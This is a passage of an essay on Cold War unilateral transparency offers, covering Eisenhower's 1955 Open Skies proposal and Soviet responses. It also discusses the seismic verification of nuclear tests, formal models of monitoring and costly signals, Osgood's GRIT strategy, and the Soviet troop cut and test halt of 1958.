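# Historical unilateral transparency offers in arms control and how rivals received them

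## What one-sided offers of openness are and what they had to prove

A unilateral transparency offer is a country's offer to let a rival, or outsiders, see military activities it has kept secret, before any treaty obliges it to. The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes made such offers during the Cold War, and the responses ranged from scorn to cooperation. In Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the two countries let each other's aircraft photograph them from above, a plan that became known as Open Skies. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused within hours. In 1986, American seismologists were working near the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan, six weeks after a private American group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow.

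McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, places Eisenhower's speech just after 4:30 p.m. and Khrushchev's refusal at a buffet dinner at 6:00. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, date their first Kazakh station to 9 July 1986, following an agreement on 28 May. These timings are firm, but the comparison between the two events is rougher, because they happened 31 years apart under different Soviet leaders and the US government was not a party to the 1986 agreement. Still, the Soviet Union had refused foreign cameras and later allowed foreign instruments some 200 kilometres from its test site, and there are several competing accounts of why.

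### Three kinds of offer

It is easy to run together three things that put very different amounts at risk.

A conditional proposal, such as Open Skies, takes effect only if the rival accepts the same terms. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) offered the Soviet Union "ample facilities for aerial reconnaissance" over the United States and asked it "to provide exactly the same facilities for us". The United States exposed nothing by making the proposal, because Soviet aircraft would not photograph its territory unless the Soviet Union agreed.

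A unilateral act is a step that a government takes before its rival has agreed to anything. The Soviet test moratorium of 1985, which Moscow could end at will, was one example. Safronchuk (1985), in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, sent the United Nations the statement in which Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, said his country would "unilaterally discontinue all nuclear explosions" from 6 August. Gorbachev called on Washington to stop too, but did not wait for an answer. The pause would run to 1 January 1986, and only an extension beyond that date depended on the United States also refraining from tests. A halt in testing is a form of restraint, but it reveals nothing by itself, because someone still has to check that the test site is quiet.

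A unilateral disclosure or invitation opens something to view and asks for nothing in return. In a White House statement of 19 December 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), the Reagan administration recalled its "unconditional invitation" to Soviet experts to come to the American test site and measure the yield of a test (the energy of the explosion) with any instruments they thought necessary. The administration said it would welcome reciprocal visits but did not require them. The Soviets did not take up the invitation for a long time. In November 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental organisation that had signed the Moscow agreement, noted in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) that the Soviets had not acted on an American invitation to watch a test and its measurement.

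Real offers can mix these categories. When Moscow floated a test moratorium in April 1985, its news agency seemed to promise a halt whatever the Americans did, but in a private message the Soviets said only that a halt "could" follow if others accepted. A retired American admiral who had lobbied for the halt called the wording "troublesome" for this reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. The seismic agreement was also mixed. It was reciprocal on paper, with three stations promised around the main test site in each country, but those in the Soviet Union came first.

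Whether an offer is conditional matters because a government can make a conditional proposal in the hope that its rival will refuse. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes one historian's term for this, "onus-shifting", and gives an American example. During the arms talks of the early 1970s, President Richard Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site visits by foreign inspectors if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several separately aimed warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly say no.

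Publicity is a poor test of sincerity, however, because governments also seek it for real openness. The CPSU Central Committee's resolution of 9 July 1986, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, gave the stations official backing and told the party's propaganda department to promote them. The publicity did not affect how well the instruments recorded earthquakes.

### Open and closed societies

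Inspection was worth more to the Americans than to the Soviets because the Soviets already knew more about American weapons than the Americans knew about theirs. According to SIPRI, a Soviet analyst could read the Defense Secretary's annual report, budget papers, congressional hearings, a steady supply of leaks, and trade journals whose articles and advertisements discussed weapons in detail. Almost nothing comparable came out of the Soviet Union. *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a Soviet nuclear industry in ten closed cities. American inspectors in Kazakhstan might have learned where facilities were, while Soviet inspectors in Nevada would mostly have added details to what they already knew.

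So one side saw the same visit as reassurance and the other saw it as a loss. According to SIPRI, the Americans considered promises to disarm without control "empty gestures", while the Soviets considered checking military activities without disarmament "tantamount to espionage". A rival could also refuse an offer it believed was made in good faith. Ambassador Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded that Khrushchev was convinced Eisenhower was sincere, but equally convinced that the plan was little more than a way of gathering intelligence.

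The United States was more open to inspection than the Soviet Union, but only by degree, since it also had secrets to protect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1951 CIA report which warned that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to conceal things but also raise "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". William Colby, a former CIA director, later doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. In one count of formal proposals that SIPRI cites, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive measures, as did 6 of 9 Soviet ones. The Soviets made far fewer proposals, but some American officials were wrong to say that they would never discuss inspection. The count doesn't show how many of these proposals either side meant seriously.

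The two sides also differed in who needed convincing. A few Soviet leaders could decide to take a risk based on secret intelligence. An American president needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and opponents could argue against it in the press. So when the United States demanded proof, it was partly seeking evidence that would hold up in public.

### The quarrel over verification

Verification means checking a claim about weapons or tests well enough to act on the result. The two governments had argued since 1946 about whether it should come before or after disarmament. That June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy, with working controls in place before the United States gave up its bombs. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the bombs first and arranging the controls afterwards. *Arms Inspection*,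 an issue of the journal *International Conciliation*, summarizes the dispute in two slogans, "no more control than there is disarmament" and "no more disarmament than there is control".

By the late 1950s the argument had moved to nuclear tests. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how both governments picked a test ban as a small, manageable first step and then fell out over the order of business. Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before any political talks, and Khrushchev at first took this for a delaying tactic. The Soviet ambassador Tsarapkin compared the Western approach to a debate about how to preserve a bearskin while "the bear itself was still in the woods". (An American might have replied that there is no point shooting the bear if the skin will rot.)

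The dispute eventually narrowed to the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. According to SIPRI, the United States reduced its demand from 20 to seven, with an undisclosed fallback of six, while the Soviet Union, which at first accepted none, would accept no more than three. The two sides were further apart than these figures suggest, because they had not agreed on how an inspection would work. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

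### Listening for a nuclear test

Underground tests were harder to verify than other tests because detection relied mainly on seismometers. An explosion sends seismic waves through the rock, and a sensitive instrument can detect them thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists then have to tell the explosion from an earthquake and estimate its size.

Seismologists can tell most earthquakes from nuclear tests by their location. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, point out that more than 90 percent of earthquakes happen under the oceans or at least 30 kilometres down, while the deepest nuclear explosions had been at about two kilometres. The shape of the seismic signal helps identify most of the rest. A bomb pushes outward in all directions and so produces almost pure P waves, the compression waves that travel fastest. In an earthquake, two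 blocks of crust slide past each other, which produces mainly S waves, slower waves that shake the rock from side to side. An explosion also produces weaker long surface waves than a shallow earthquake of the same energy, so seismologists compare the strength of long and short waves. Sykes and Evernden were certain that a suitable network could detect a secret programme of tests as small as one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

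To get a yield, seismologists measure the size of a wave, correct it for distance, and express it as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They turn the magnitude into kilotons with a formula that they have fitted to explosions of known yield. In 1959 American and Soviet scientists met to examine the signals from a new series of American underground tests, and came away with two formulas, where *M* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons:

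- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the choice of formula hardly mattered for tests near that size. At one kiloton, where log *Y* is zero, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so by Barth's account a one-kiloton test would have to stand out from 25,000 similar earthquakes a year under the American formula, compared with 3,000 under the Soviet one. The first figure made a test ban look very hard to monitor. Decades later, NSF (1996), the US National Science Foundation, equated one kiloton with a magnitude of about 4.25, close to the Soviet value. That does not quite prove the Soviets right about the American tests, because the relation between yield and magnitude depends on the rock.

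The rock beneath the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs seismic energy, while the rock beneath the Kazakh site is cold and carries it well. A Soviet test therefore looks bigger from abroad than an American test of the same yield, unless analysts correct for the difference. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, blamed poor corrections for American charges that the Soviets had broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Thomas Cochran had negotiated the seismic agreement and was hardly neutral, but the geology is not in dispute. Even in 1986, the US government put the uncertainty of its Soviet yield estimates at a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons could mean anything from 75 to 300.

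A country could also try to hide a test by decoupling, which means firing the bomb in a large underground cavity. The pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock flexes instead of crushing and sends out a much weaker signal. American scientists worked out the theory in 1958 at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a test ban, and calculated that the signal might shrink by a factor of as much as 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the Hiroshima bomb, could then pass for one kiloton. Soviet scientists answered that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. The Soviet scientists were wrong, and the first American figure was too high. By the late 1980s seismologists put the reduction at about 70 for slow vibrations and about 7 to 10 for fast ones, and thought it infeasible to secretly dig a cavity big enough for more than ten kilotons.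 There was still real doubt about small tests. Fast vibrations were the more useful ones to measure because decoupling weakened them less, but they fade with distance. Instruments inside the Soviet Union were therefore the best remedy, which gave the Kazakh stations practical as well as symbolic value.

### What could become of an offer, and why

A rival dismisses an offer when it refuses or ignores it and takes no corresponding step, even if it replies politely. It matches an offer when it takes a similar step of its own, with or without a signed agreement, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did in 1958 when they all stopped nuclear testing while they negotiated. McDonnell notes that the pause held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. An offer becomes agreed verification when both governments accept a way for each to check the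 other's claims, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 when they measured one nuclear test in each country on site. The Kazakh stations of July 1986 were not yet agreed verification because only one of the two governments supported them.

Four factors could explain why offers ended so differently, and more than one can apply to a single case. The first is unequal gains, where a government refuses openness that would expose more of its own secrets than it would learn of its rival's. The second is sacrifice, where a rival starts to believe an offer once the offering side gives up something that an insincere government would keep. Gorbachev made this case for himself in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*, writing that his country had "paid a certain price" for not testing. The third is the receiver's motives and beliefs, since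 a White House that thought it needed nuclear tests to keep its deterrent credible would turn down a moratorium however sincere the Soviets were. The fourth is the involvement of outside intermediaries. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), claim that scientists and non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot.

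## Open Skies in 1955 and the view that unequal gains sink an offer

Open Skies is the best evidence for the view that governments refuse openness when they would reveal more than they learn. Eisenhower told his British allies beforehand that the United States would lose nothing by the exchange, and Khrushchev rejected the offer even though he accepted that Eisenhower was sincere.

### From Quantico to Geneva

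Eisenhower went to the summit reluctantly. McDonnell recounts that at a National Security Council meeting in February 1955, Eisenhower compared disarmament to the fate of Carthage, whose citizens trusted Roman promises and gave up their weapons, only for Rome to attack them. His defence policy relied on nuclear weapons because they cost less than large armies, and he worried that disarmament talks would erode the American lead. But allies and voters wanted a summit, so he needed a proposal that looked constructive and preserved that lead.

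In May the Soviets proposed cuts in forces, a staged ban on nuclear weapons, and control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to watch for mobilisation. Eisenhower asked his adviser Nelson Rockefeller for a response. Rockefeller gathered 11 specialists at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, for six days of meetings that ended on 10 June. Their stated purpose was to find "methods of exploiting Communist bloc vulnerabilities" before the summit. Their suggestions included a convention that would let any country's aircraft fly over any other country for peaceful purposes.

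At least one reader thought the panel far too trusting, even though the idea's origin makes it sound like a trap. Corso (1955), a lieutenant colonel, reviewed the group's work in a memo titled *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*. He complained that the panel considered trust essential to arms control, when Communists "cannot be trusted". The specialists seem to have wanted to embarrass the Soviets, but also to have thought some kind of agreement was possible.

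Eisenhower discussed the idea over breakfast in Geneva on 20 July with Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, and Harold Macmillan, the foreign secretary. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955), he said he would be willing to agree to mutual overflights because the Russians already knew where American installations were, and he did not feel that the United States would lose anything. He pointed out that the government's published history of the atomic bomb project contained a plan of the Hanford plutonium works, "a perfect bomber's map". When his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried about Soviet aircraft seeing war games, Eisenhower said he would just as soon let them watch. This is strong evidence that he expected an information advantage (learning more than he revealed), because he was talking privately to allies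 and had no reason to exaggerate it.

At lunch Eisenhower saw Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and a friend from the war. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Luncheon* (1955) records that Eisenhower conceded that either country could hide 500 atomic bombs from any inspector, but not its airfields, long-range bombers or missile factories. Without mentioning inspection from the air, he asked whether inspecting such large installations would be politically possible in the Soviet Union. Zhukov said it would be, and agreed in principle.

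McDonnell thinks he left them out on purpose, so that the Soviets would later have to reject something they had seemed to favour. This is a guess, since McDonnell admits that Eisenhower never explained himself. Eisenhower also had not settled his plans by lunchtime. The State Department (1955), in notes to its published records, quotes Livingston Merchant, an American diplomat who attended a meeting at six that evening. Nobody there objected to the proposal, but they argued over whether it should stand alone or be part of a longer speech, and Merchant had the impression that Eisenhower left the timing open. Eisenhower and his advisers were also keeping the plan from most of their own delegation, which would be reason enough not to describe it to a Soviet minister.

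### The speech and the refusal

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the session on 21 July, although Khrushchev, who led the Communist Party, had more power. Bulganin was the first to speak on disarmament. He accepted a Western proposal to limit the American, Soviet and Chinese armed forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, and asked the four powers present to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

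In the text printed with the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower said that no known method of inspection could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons, and that many past disarmament plans therefore went further than inspectors could check. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union start by giving each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments, and then let each other photograph them from the air. Arms reductions would follow once the system had proved effective. Eden and the French prime minister, Edgar Faure, praised the speech, and Bulganin made a few polite remarks about the usefulness of frank statements.

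Khrushchev was less polite about the plan at the buffet afterwards, though he stayed civil to its author. By Bohlen's account, he said it would only help the two intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, and that it left armaments as they were and even allowed them to increase. Eisenhower turned to Zhukov and said he would surely have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. McDonnell treats Zhukov's siding with Khrushchev as a reversal, but Zhukov's position had changed less than it seems. At lunch he had agreed to a different kind of inspection and had kept saying that the main thing was to reduce forces.

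Eisenhower told the story differently a week later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he said that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly a propaganda move, and had asked him to accept the Soviet plan of May instead. Eisenhower offered to take the Soviet plan if the Soviets would take his, and Khrushchev then "ran out". Bohlen's note doesn't mention propaganda. Each man may have remembered a different part of the conversation, but the note is the earlier record and the better guide to what Khrushchev objected to that evening.

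Bulganin answered publicly on 4 August in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. He objected that both countries were so vast that either could hide anything it liked, and that the plan left out forces and bases in other countries. The Air & Space Forces Association's magazine article *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) quotes both objections. The United States submitted a written version of the plan to a UN disarmament subcommittee on 30 August, and Bulganin rejected that too, in a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September.

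### How inspection can give away too much

An inspector who can tell whether a country is keeping an agreement can usually learn other things too. A photograph that shows no bombers massing at an airfield also shows where the airfield is. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and use a mathematical model to work out when it makes agreement impossible.

In the model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to stop it. They bargain over a disputed prize, round after round. In each round the first state can pay a cost, *k*, to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other state notices the attempt with probability *τ*, which rises as the first state opens itself to monitoring. The watching state can respond with an attack or an arms race. In slightly simplified notation, a deal that includes monitoring has to pass two tests:

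- Cheating in secret must not pay: *δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*
- Exploiting the openness must not pay: 1 + *δW*(*τ*) − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*δ* is how much each side values the next round compared with this one. In the first test, *S* is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal, and *G* is what the cheater gains by arming successfully instead of being punished. In the second test, *W* is what the watching state could get from a conflict with a rival whose secrets it has seen. *N* and *V* are what the other state can expect if it shuts out the monitors and tries to arm, depending on whether it succeeds. The right-hand side is the value of the whole prize over all future rounds.

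More openness makes the first test easier to pass, because a cheater is more likely to lose the benefits of the deal. It makes the second test harder, because *W* rises with *τ* while the size of the prize stays the same. Openness must therefore be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to be safe for the state being watched. Suppose monitors need a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat, but anything above 40 percent also reveals enough targets to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of openness passes both tests, and the two sides cannot make a deal that depends on inspection. They can still make a deal if the watching state's own spies and satellites are good enough.

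If monitoring revealed only compliance, however, some deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could add monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. A refusal to be inspected is therefore also poor evidence that a state is hiding wrongdoing. In the proofs in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, a state without a deal stays closed even though everyone already knows it is arming, because closure protects it in a conflict.

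The model fits Open Skies only loosely, because Eisenhower's plan did not limit any weapons. In the model, the inspected state gets a better share of the prize in return for openness. Eisenhower offered the Soviets less fear of surprise attack and the prospect of arms reductions later. When Khrushchev objected that armaments would stay where they were, he was complaining that the Soviets would have to open up at once in return for reductions that might never come. This helps explain the refusal, but it also means that unequal information was only part of the problem.

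Coe and Vaynman give 1955 only a couple of sentences, and their best evidence comes from other cases. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its armed forces because visitors would discover how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". So even a fairly open society could refuse inspection to hide its weakness. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets to expose, which suggests that it did not object to inspectors on principle. During the talks on medium-range missiles in the 1980s, American engineers designed a sensor to stand at the gate of a Soviet factory and detect banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two governments, which had failed to agree on inspections a few years earlier, now agreed to them.

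### What the Soviets were afraid of

At the buffet, Khrushchev spoke of intelligence gathering by both sides and did not say that the exchange was unequal. Bulganin's complaint about bases abroad comes closer to the unequal-gains view, since the United States had far more of them and Soviet cameras would have missed the American forces nearest to Soviet territory. Later that year, according to the Air & Space Forces Association, Soviet officials began to say that the flights would help the US Air Force identify targets. This was hard to reconcile with Bulganin's argument that a large country could hide anything, because photographs that showed so little would have been little use to a bomber crew.

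Fear of targeting is still the most plausible motive. American analysts reached the same conclusion in a secret 1963 paper cited by Coe and Vaynman, writing that access to Soviet territory might improve an American strike on Soviet weapons. But that was an outside estimate made eight years after the offer, and records of internal Soviet discussions are scarce.

The evidence that Soviet leaders feared exposing weakness is more direct but concerns the 1980s. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, argued against inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would see how disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also wrote that resistance to inspection had been largely an effort to hide weakness. This embarrassment threatened the generals' standing more than the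 country's safety, and it would be a stretch to assume that Khrushchev had the same motives. The 1956 article suggests another reason, that photographs would have documented Soviet forced-labour camps, but cites no Soviet source for it.

Not all Americans thought the United States would gain more, either. The *Chicago Tribune* warned that the plan would give Soviet planners exactly what they needed for a surprise attack, and Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft dropping nuclear bombs during a supposedly peaceful flight. In 1951, CIA analysts had thought that inspection would teach the Americans more about general conditions in the Soviet Union, but that the Soviets would "gain heavily" from a close look at American atomic research. Eisenhower told his advisers after Geneva that the exchange of blueprints would of course exclude nuclear weapon designs, so the American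 proposal left out the subject on which the Soviets had the most to learn.

### Whether Eisenhower meant it

Press opinion divided at once, as Time's collection of reactions, *IKE'S PROPOSAL*, shows. James Reston of the *New York Times* wrote that Eisenhower had "joined the propaganda parade with a vengeance", and thought the plan unrealistic, illegal under American law and sure to fail. The *Chicago Tribune* concluded that the United States was trying to prove Soviet insincerity "by demonstrating our own insincerity". London's *News Chronicle* also gave the plan almost no chance, but said that everyone in the room had seen a man saying what he deeply felt.

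Reston also reported, wrongly, that the White House had consulted Congress little or not at all. A note to Dulles, in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, shows that officials had discussed the plan with seven congressional leaders by the morning of the speech and expected no difficulties. The offer's spontaneity was at least partly staged. In the telegram itself, Dulles insisted that nobody in Washington should hint that the move was "premeditated and prearranged", because of relations with the British and French.

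Eisenhower may have staged the offer and still wanted the Soviets to accept it. According to McDonnell, the historians John Lewis Gaddis and David Tal both consider him sincere. McDonnell agrees, but thinks he also wanted a quick propaganda win. According to the study *Open Skies*, Eisenhower meant to test whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament and, if they accepted, to lift some of their secrecy. His private behaviour fits this. When Khrushchev remarked the next day that people at conferences made proposals in order to have them refused, Eisenhower said he looked him in the eye and told him, "Take me up on my proposal." Dulles then urged the National Security Council not to treat the plan as a stunt, and to wait at least a month before criticising the Soviets for refusing it.

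I would not expect any of this to have reassured Moscow.

An insincere president could have made the same speech, since the United States stood to gain intelligence if the Soviets accepted and a propaganda victory if they refused. Soviet leaders could trust Eisenhower personally and still have no way to tell whether his government meant the offer or only wanted to blame them for refusing it.

### Three cases compared

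In a study for the American research organisation CNA, McDonnell compares Open Skies with two later cases to try to separate the effect of unequal gains from other causes. He counts the first, the 1958 test halt, as a success that turned into a failure. The second is an understanding of 1964 to 1966 that kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons through NATO and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

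McDonnell asked the same seven questions about each case, including whether one side would gain an advantage, whether American officials thought cheating would be easy to hide, and whether the two countries saw a common threat. Three of the answers were linked to success: neither side expected to gain on the other, leaders were thinking years ahead, and cheating was hard to conceal. Open Skies met only the third condition, since a refusal to let an aircraft in would have been obvious immediately.

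This supports the unequal-gains view only weakly. McDonnell picked the three factors after seeing which ones matched the outcomes, so the same cases cannot test them. In Open Skies, unequal gains and short-term thinking appeared together, and in the test halt all three conditions worsened together, so neither case shows which factor was responsible. Some of the questions are also about what American officials believed, although it was the Soviets who refused in 1955. The favorable rating on cheating also depends on what counts as cheating. A blocked flight would have been easy to detect, but Eisenhower had told Zhukov that 500 hidden bombs would not be.

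### Whether a different offer could have succeeded

McDonnell blames part of the failure on publicity, and a quieter approach would have had some merit. Zhukov had been receptive in private. Eisenhower came away thinking that the Soviet delegates disagreed among themselves and that some of them took the plan seriously. A few weeks of confidential talks might have given those delegates time to argue for the plan.

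Still, Khrushchev had no audience to impress at the buffet, and he objected to the plan itself. Private talks would probably have led to a slower, more polite refusal.

The Americans did try to put together a more balanced package, which makes it a better test of the unequal-gains view. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that he might accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals, and the United States later added Soviet-style ground posts to its plan. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, the United States had also extended the plan to overseas bases before the end of August 1955, which dealt with one of Bulganin's two complaints. The Soviets did not accept. In November their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said they would consider aerial photography in the final stage of disarmament, which neither government expected to reach. In early 1956 they softened this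 position, saying they would consider it at an unspecified stage once confidence between states had grown.

The Soviets' condition was the limit of 1.5 million men that Western governments had proposed in 1952, expecting them to refuse. After the Soviets accepted it in May 1955, American officials realised that they would have to abandon or strip their overseas bases to comply, so they backed away and offered a limit of 2.5 million instead. In the summer of 1956 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, stopped insisting that aerial inspection come before disarmament and hinted at a trial over a small part of each country. Gromyko, who had been calling the flights "notorious", did not reply directly.

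The bargaining suggests that unequal gains made Soviet openness harder to obtain, though perhaps not impossible. Sharing information more evenly was not enough, and the Soviets asked for concessions on troops and bases in return. Whether they would then have let the aircraft in is unknown, because the United States was unwilling to make those concessions.

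## The view that costly restraint persuades a rival

Eisenhower gave up nothing by proposing Open Skies. Some psychologists and political scientists think a government does better to make a sacrifice first, because rivals find that more convincing than speeches. The 1958 halt in nuclear testing seems to offer only weak support for this view. The Soviets stopped in March and the Americans had stopped by November, but the Soviet sacrifice was small and the Americans had other reasons to follow.

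### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, noticed that the United States and the Soviet Union had built up their weapons without any agreement, by responding to each other. He thought they could reduce them the same way. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a Harvard audience that every Cold War move brought on a matching military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". He spoke about six weeks after the Soviets had resumed nuclear testing.

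Charles Osgood called his strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. He argued that people who see their own country as good and the rival as wicked will assume that a friendly move by the rival is a trick, so a single gesture achieves little. A government therefore needs a long series of small steps, all clearly meant to reduce tension.

Osgood's *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983) gives ten rules for unilateral restraint. The government should announce each step in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the rival to respond in some form. It should not say exactly what response it wants, because that sounds like a demand and implies a threat. Osgood believed that freely choosing to reciprocate would change a rival's attitude more than anything the first government did.

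On this view, a government that announces a step should carry it out on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing. Each step should be as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible. If the rival does not respond, the government should keep taking steps for a considerable time, "like the steady pounding on a nail". It also can't mix friendly steps with threats, since each would make the other less believable.

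Under Osgood's strategy, a country takes larger steps only if its rival reciprocates. Otherwise it continues with steps of about the same risk. No step may weaken the country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack or resist a conventional one, and the country should spread its steps across different regions and subjects to avoid becoming weak in any one place. Osgood warned against opening with a large, sudden concession, which a rival might take for a loss of confidence and exploit. According to Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, he emphasized these protections much more in 1980 than when he first set out the strategy.

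A government using GRIT is more patient than one using tit-for-tat, a game theory strategy in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's moves. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, compare both with what they call conditional reciprocity, where a government says exactly what it wants in return and reverses its step if it doesn't get it, an approach Osgood would probably have considered a demand.

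### Signals that an insincere state would not send

Osgood wanted to change how rivals felt about each other, while the political scientist Robert Jervis was more interested in what one government could infer from another's behaviour. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that in a 1970 book Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can send "on the cheap", from indices, which it cannot fake because they are too costly or too closely tied to its character. A promise not to invade is a signal, while scrapping the equipment for an invasion is closer to an index. Later writers mostly call these "cheap talk" and "costly signals".

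Kydd (2000) worked out when costly signals can reassure a suspicious rival. In such models, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a rival that lowers its guard than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Both do worst if they lower their guard and the rival exploits them. A risky first step is therefore informative only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take that risk to achieve cooperation.

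An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is sincere, and the rival then makes an offer. The government should revise its belief using Bayes' rule, where *p* is its starting belief, *s* is the chance that a sincere state would make the offer, and *i* is the chance that an insincere one would:

new belief = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*i*]

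- If *s* is 90 percent and *i* is 80 percent, the new belief is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 percent.
- If *s* is 60 percent and *i* is 10 percent, the new belief is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60 percent.

The second offer is far more convincing than the first, even though sincere states make it less often, because insincere states hardly ever make it. So a government that wants to convince its rival should look for steps that a cheat would hate to take, which may not be the ones that look most generous.

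But a step can be so risky that even sincere states won't take it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a formal model, finds a role for one-sided reassurance when its costs are intermediate, though untrustworthy states sometimes imitate it even then. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with people in a laboratory and found strong support for it, with trust growing when the early stakes were low but not too low. However, the participants were not risking nuclear war and did not have to answer to military leaders.

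This makes GRIT look a bit weak, since Osgood wanted every step to be safe, and insincere states can take safe steps too. His answer would be to repeat them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sincere states would take each small step 90 percent of the time and insincere ones 60 percent. One step raises a 20 percent belief that a state is sincere only to 27 percent, but five in a row raise it to about two-thirds. That works only if an insincere state decides on each step separately. A government that has decided to fake a whole peace campaign will take all five, so its rival will know little more after the fifth than after the first.

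### A troop cut that Washington discounted

On 6 January 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 300,000 men, in addition to the 1.84 million it had announced cutting in 1955 and 1956. The new cut included 41,000 men in East Germany and 17,000 in Hungary. Moscow described it as a unilateral step and said the Western powers would help reduce tension by doing the same.

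Three days later the State Department sent its analysis to the American mission at NATO, in a cable printed in the U.S. Department of State's *FRUS, 1958-60*, a volume of diplomatic records. The analysts were unimpressed, since the Soviets had given no date for finishing the cut and would not say how many men they had under arms. The Soviets might just be completing the earlier reductions, as the American ambassador in Moscow thought likely, or sending home men they had called up during a Middle East crisis the previous autumn. New weapons also let them manage with fewer soldiers, and the Soviet economy could use the labour.

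An insincere Soviet government would have had almost as much reason to announce the cut as a sincere one. The announcement also broke Osgood's rule about verification, because outsiders can't easily check a reduction from a number they don't know. Khrushchev's other behaviour weakened the announcement's effect too. Bunn and Holloway note that he boasted about Soviet missiles and told the West that communism would "bury" capitalism, although GRIT requires a government to stop making threats.

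Yet the reductions of these years were real, and Bunn and Holloway put the total at more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. The Eisenhower administration treated them as propaganda and made no cooperative response. When Kennedy, who succeeded Eisenhower in 1961, asked for more missiles and called up reserves during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev publicly dropped the further cuts he had announced the year before. So a large reduction in a rival's army can fail to reassure if the rival seems to have wanted a smaller army anyway.

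### The test halt of 1958

The costly-signal argument explains the American reaction to the troop cut well, but the next Soviet announcement is harder to explain this way. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to stop too, while reserving the right to resume if they did not.

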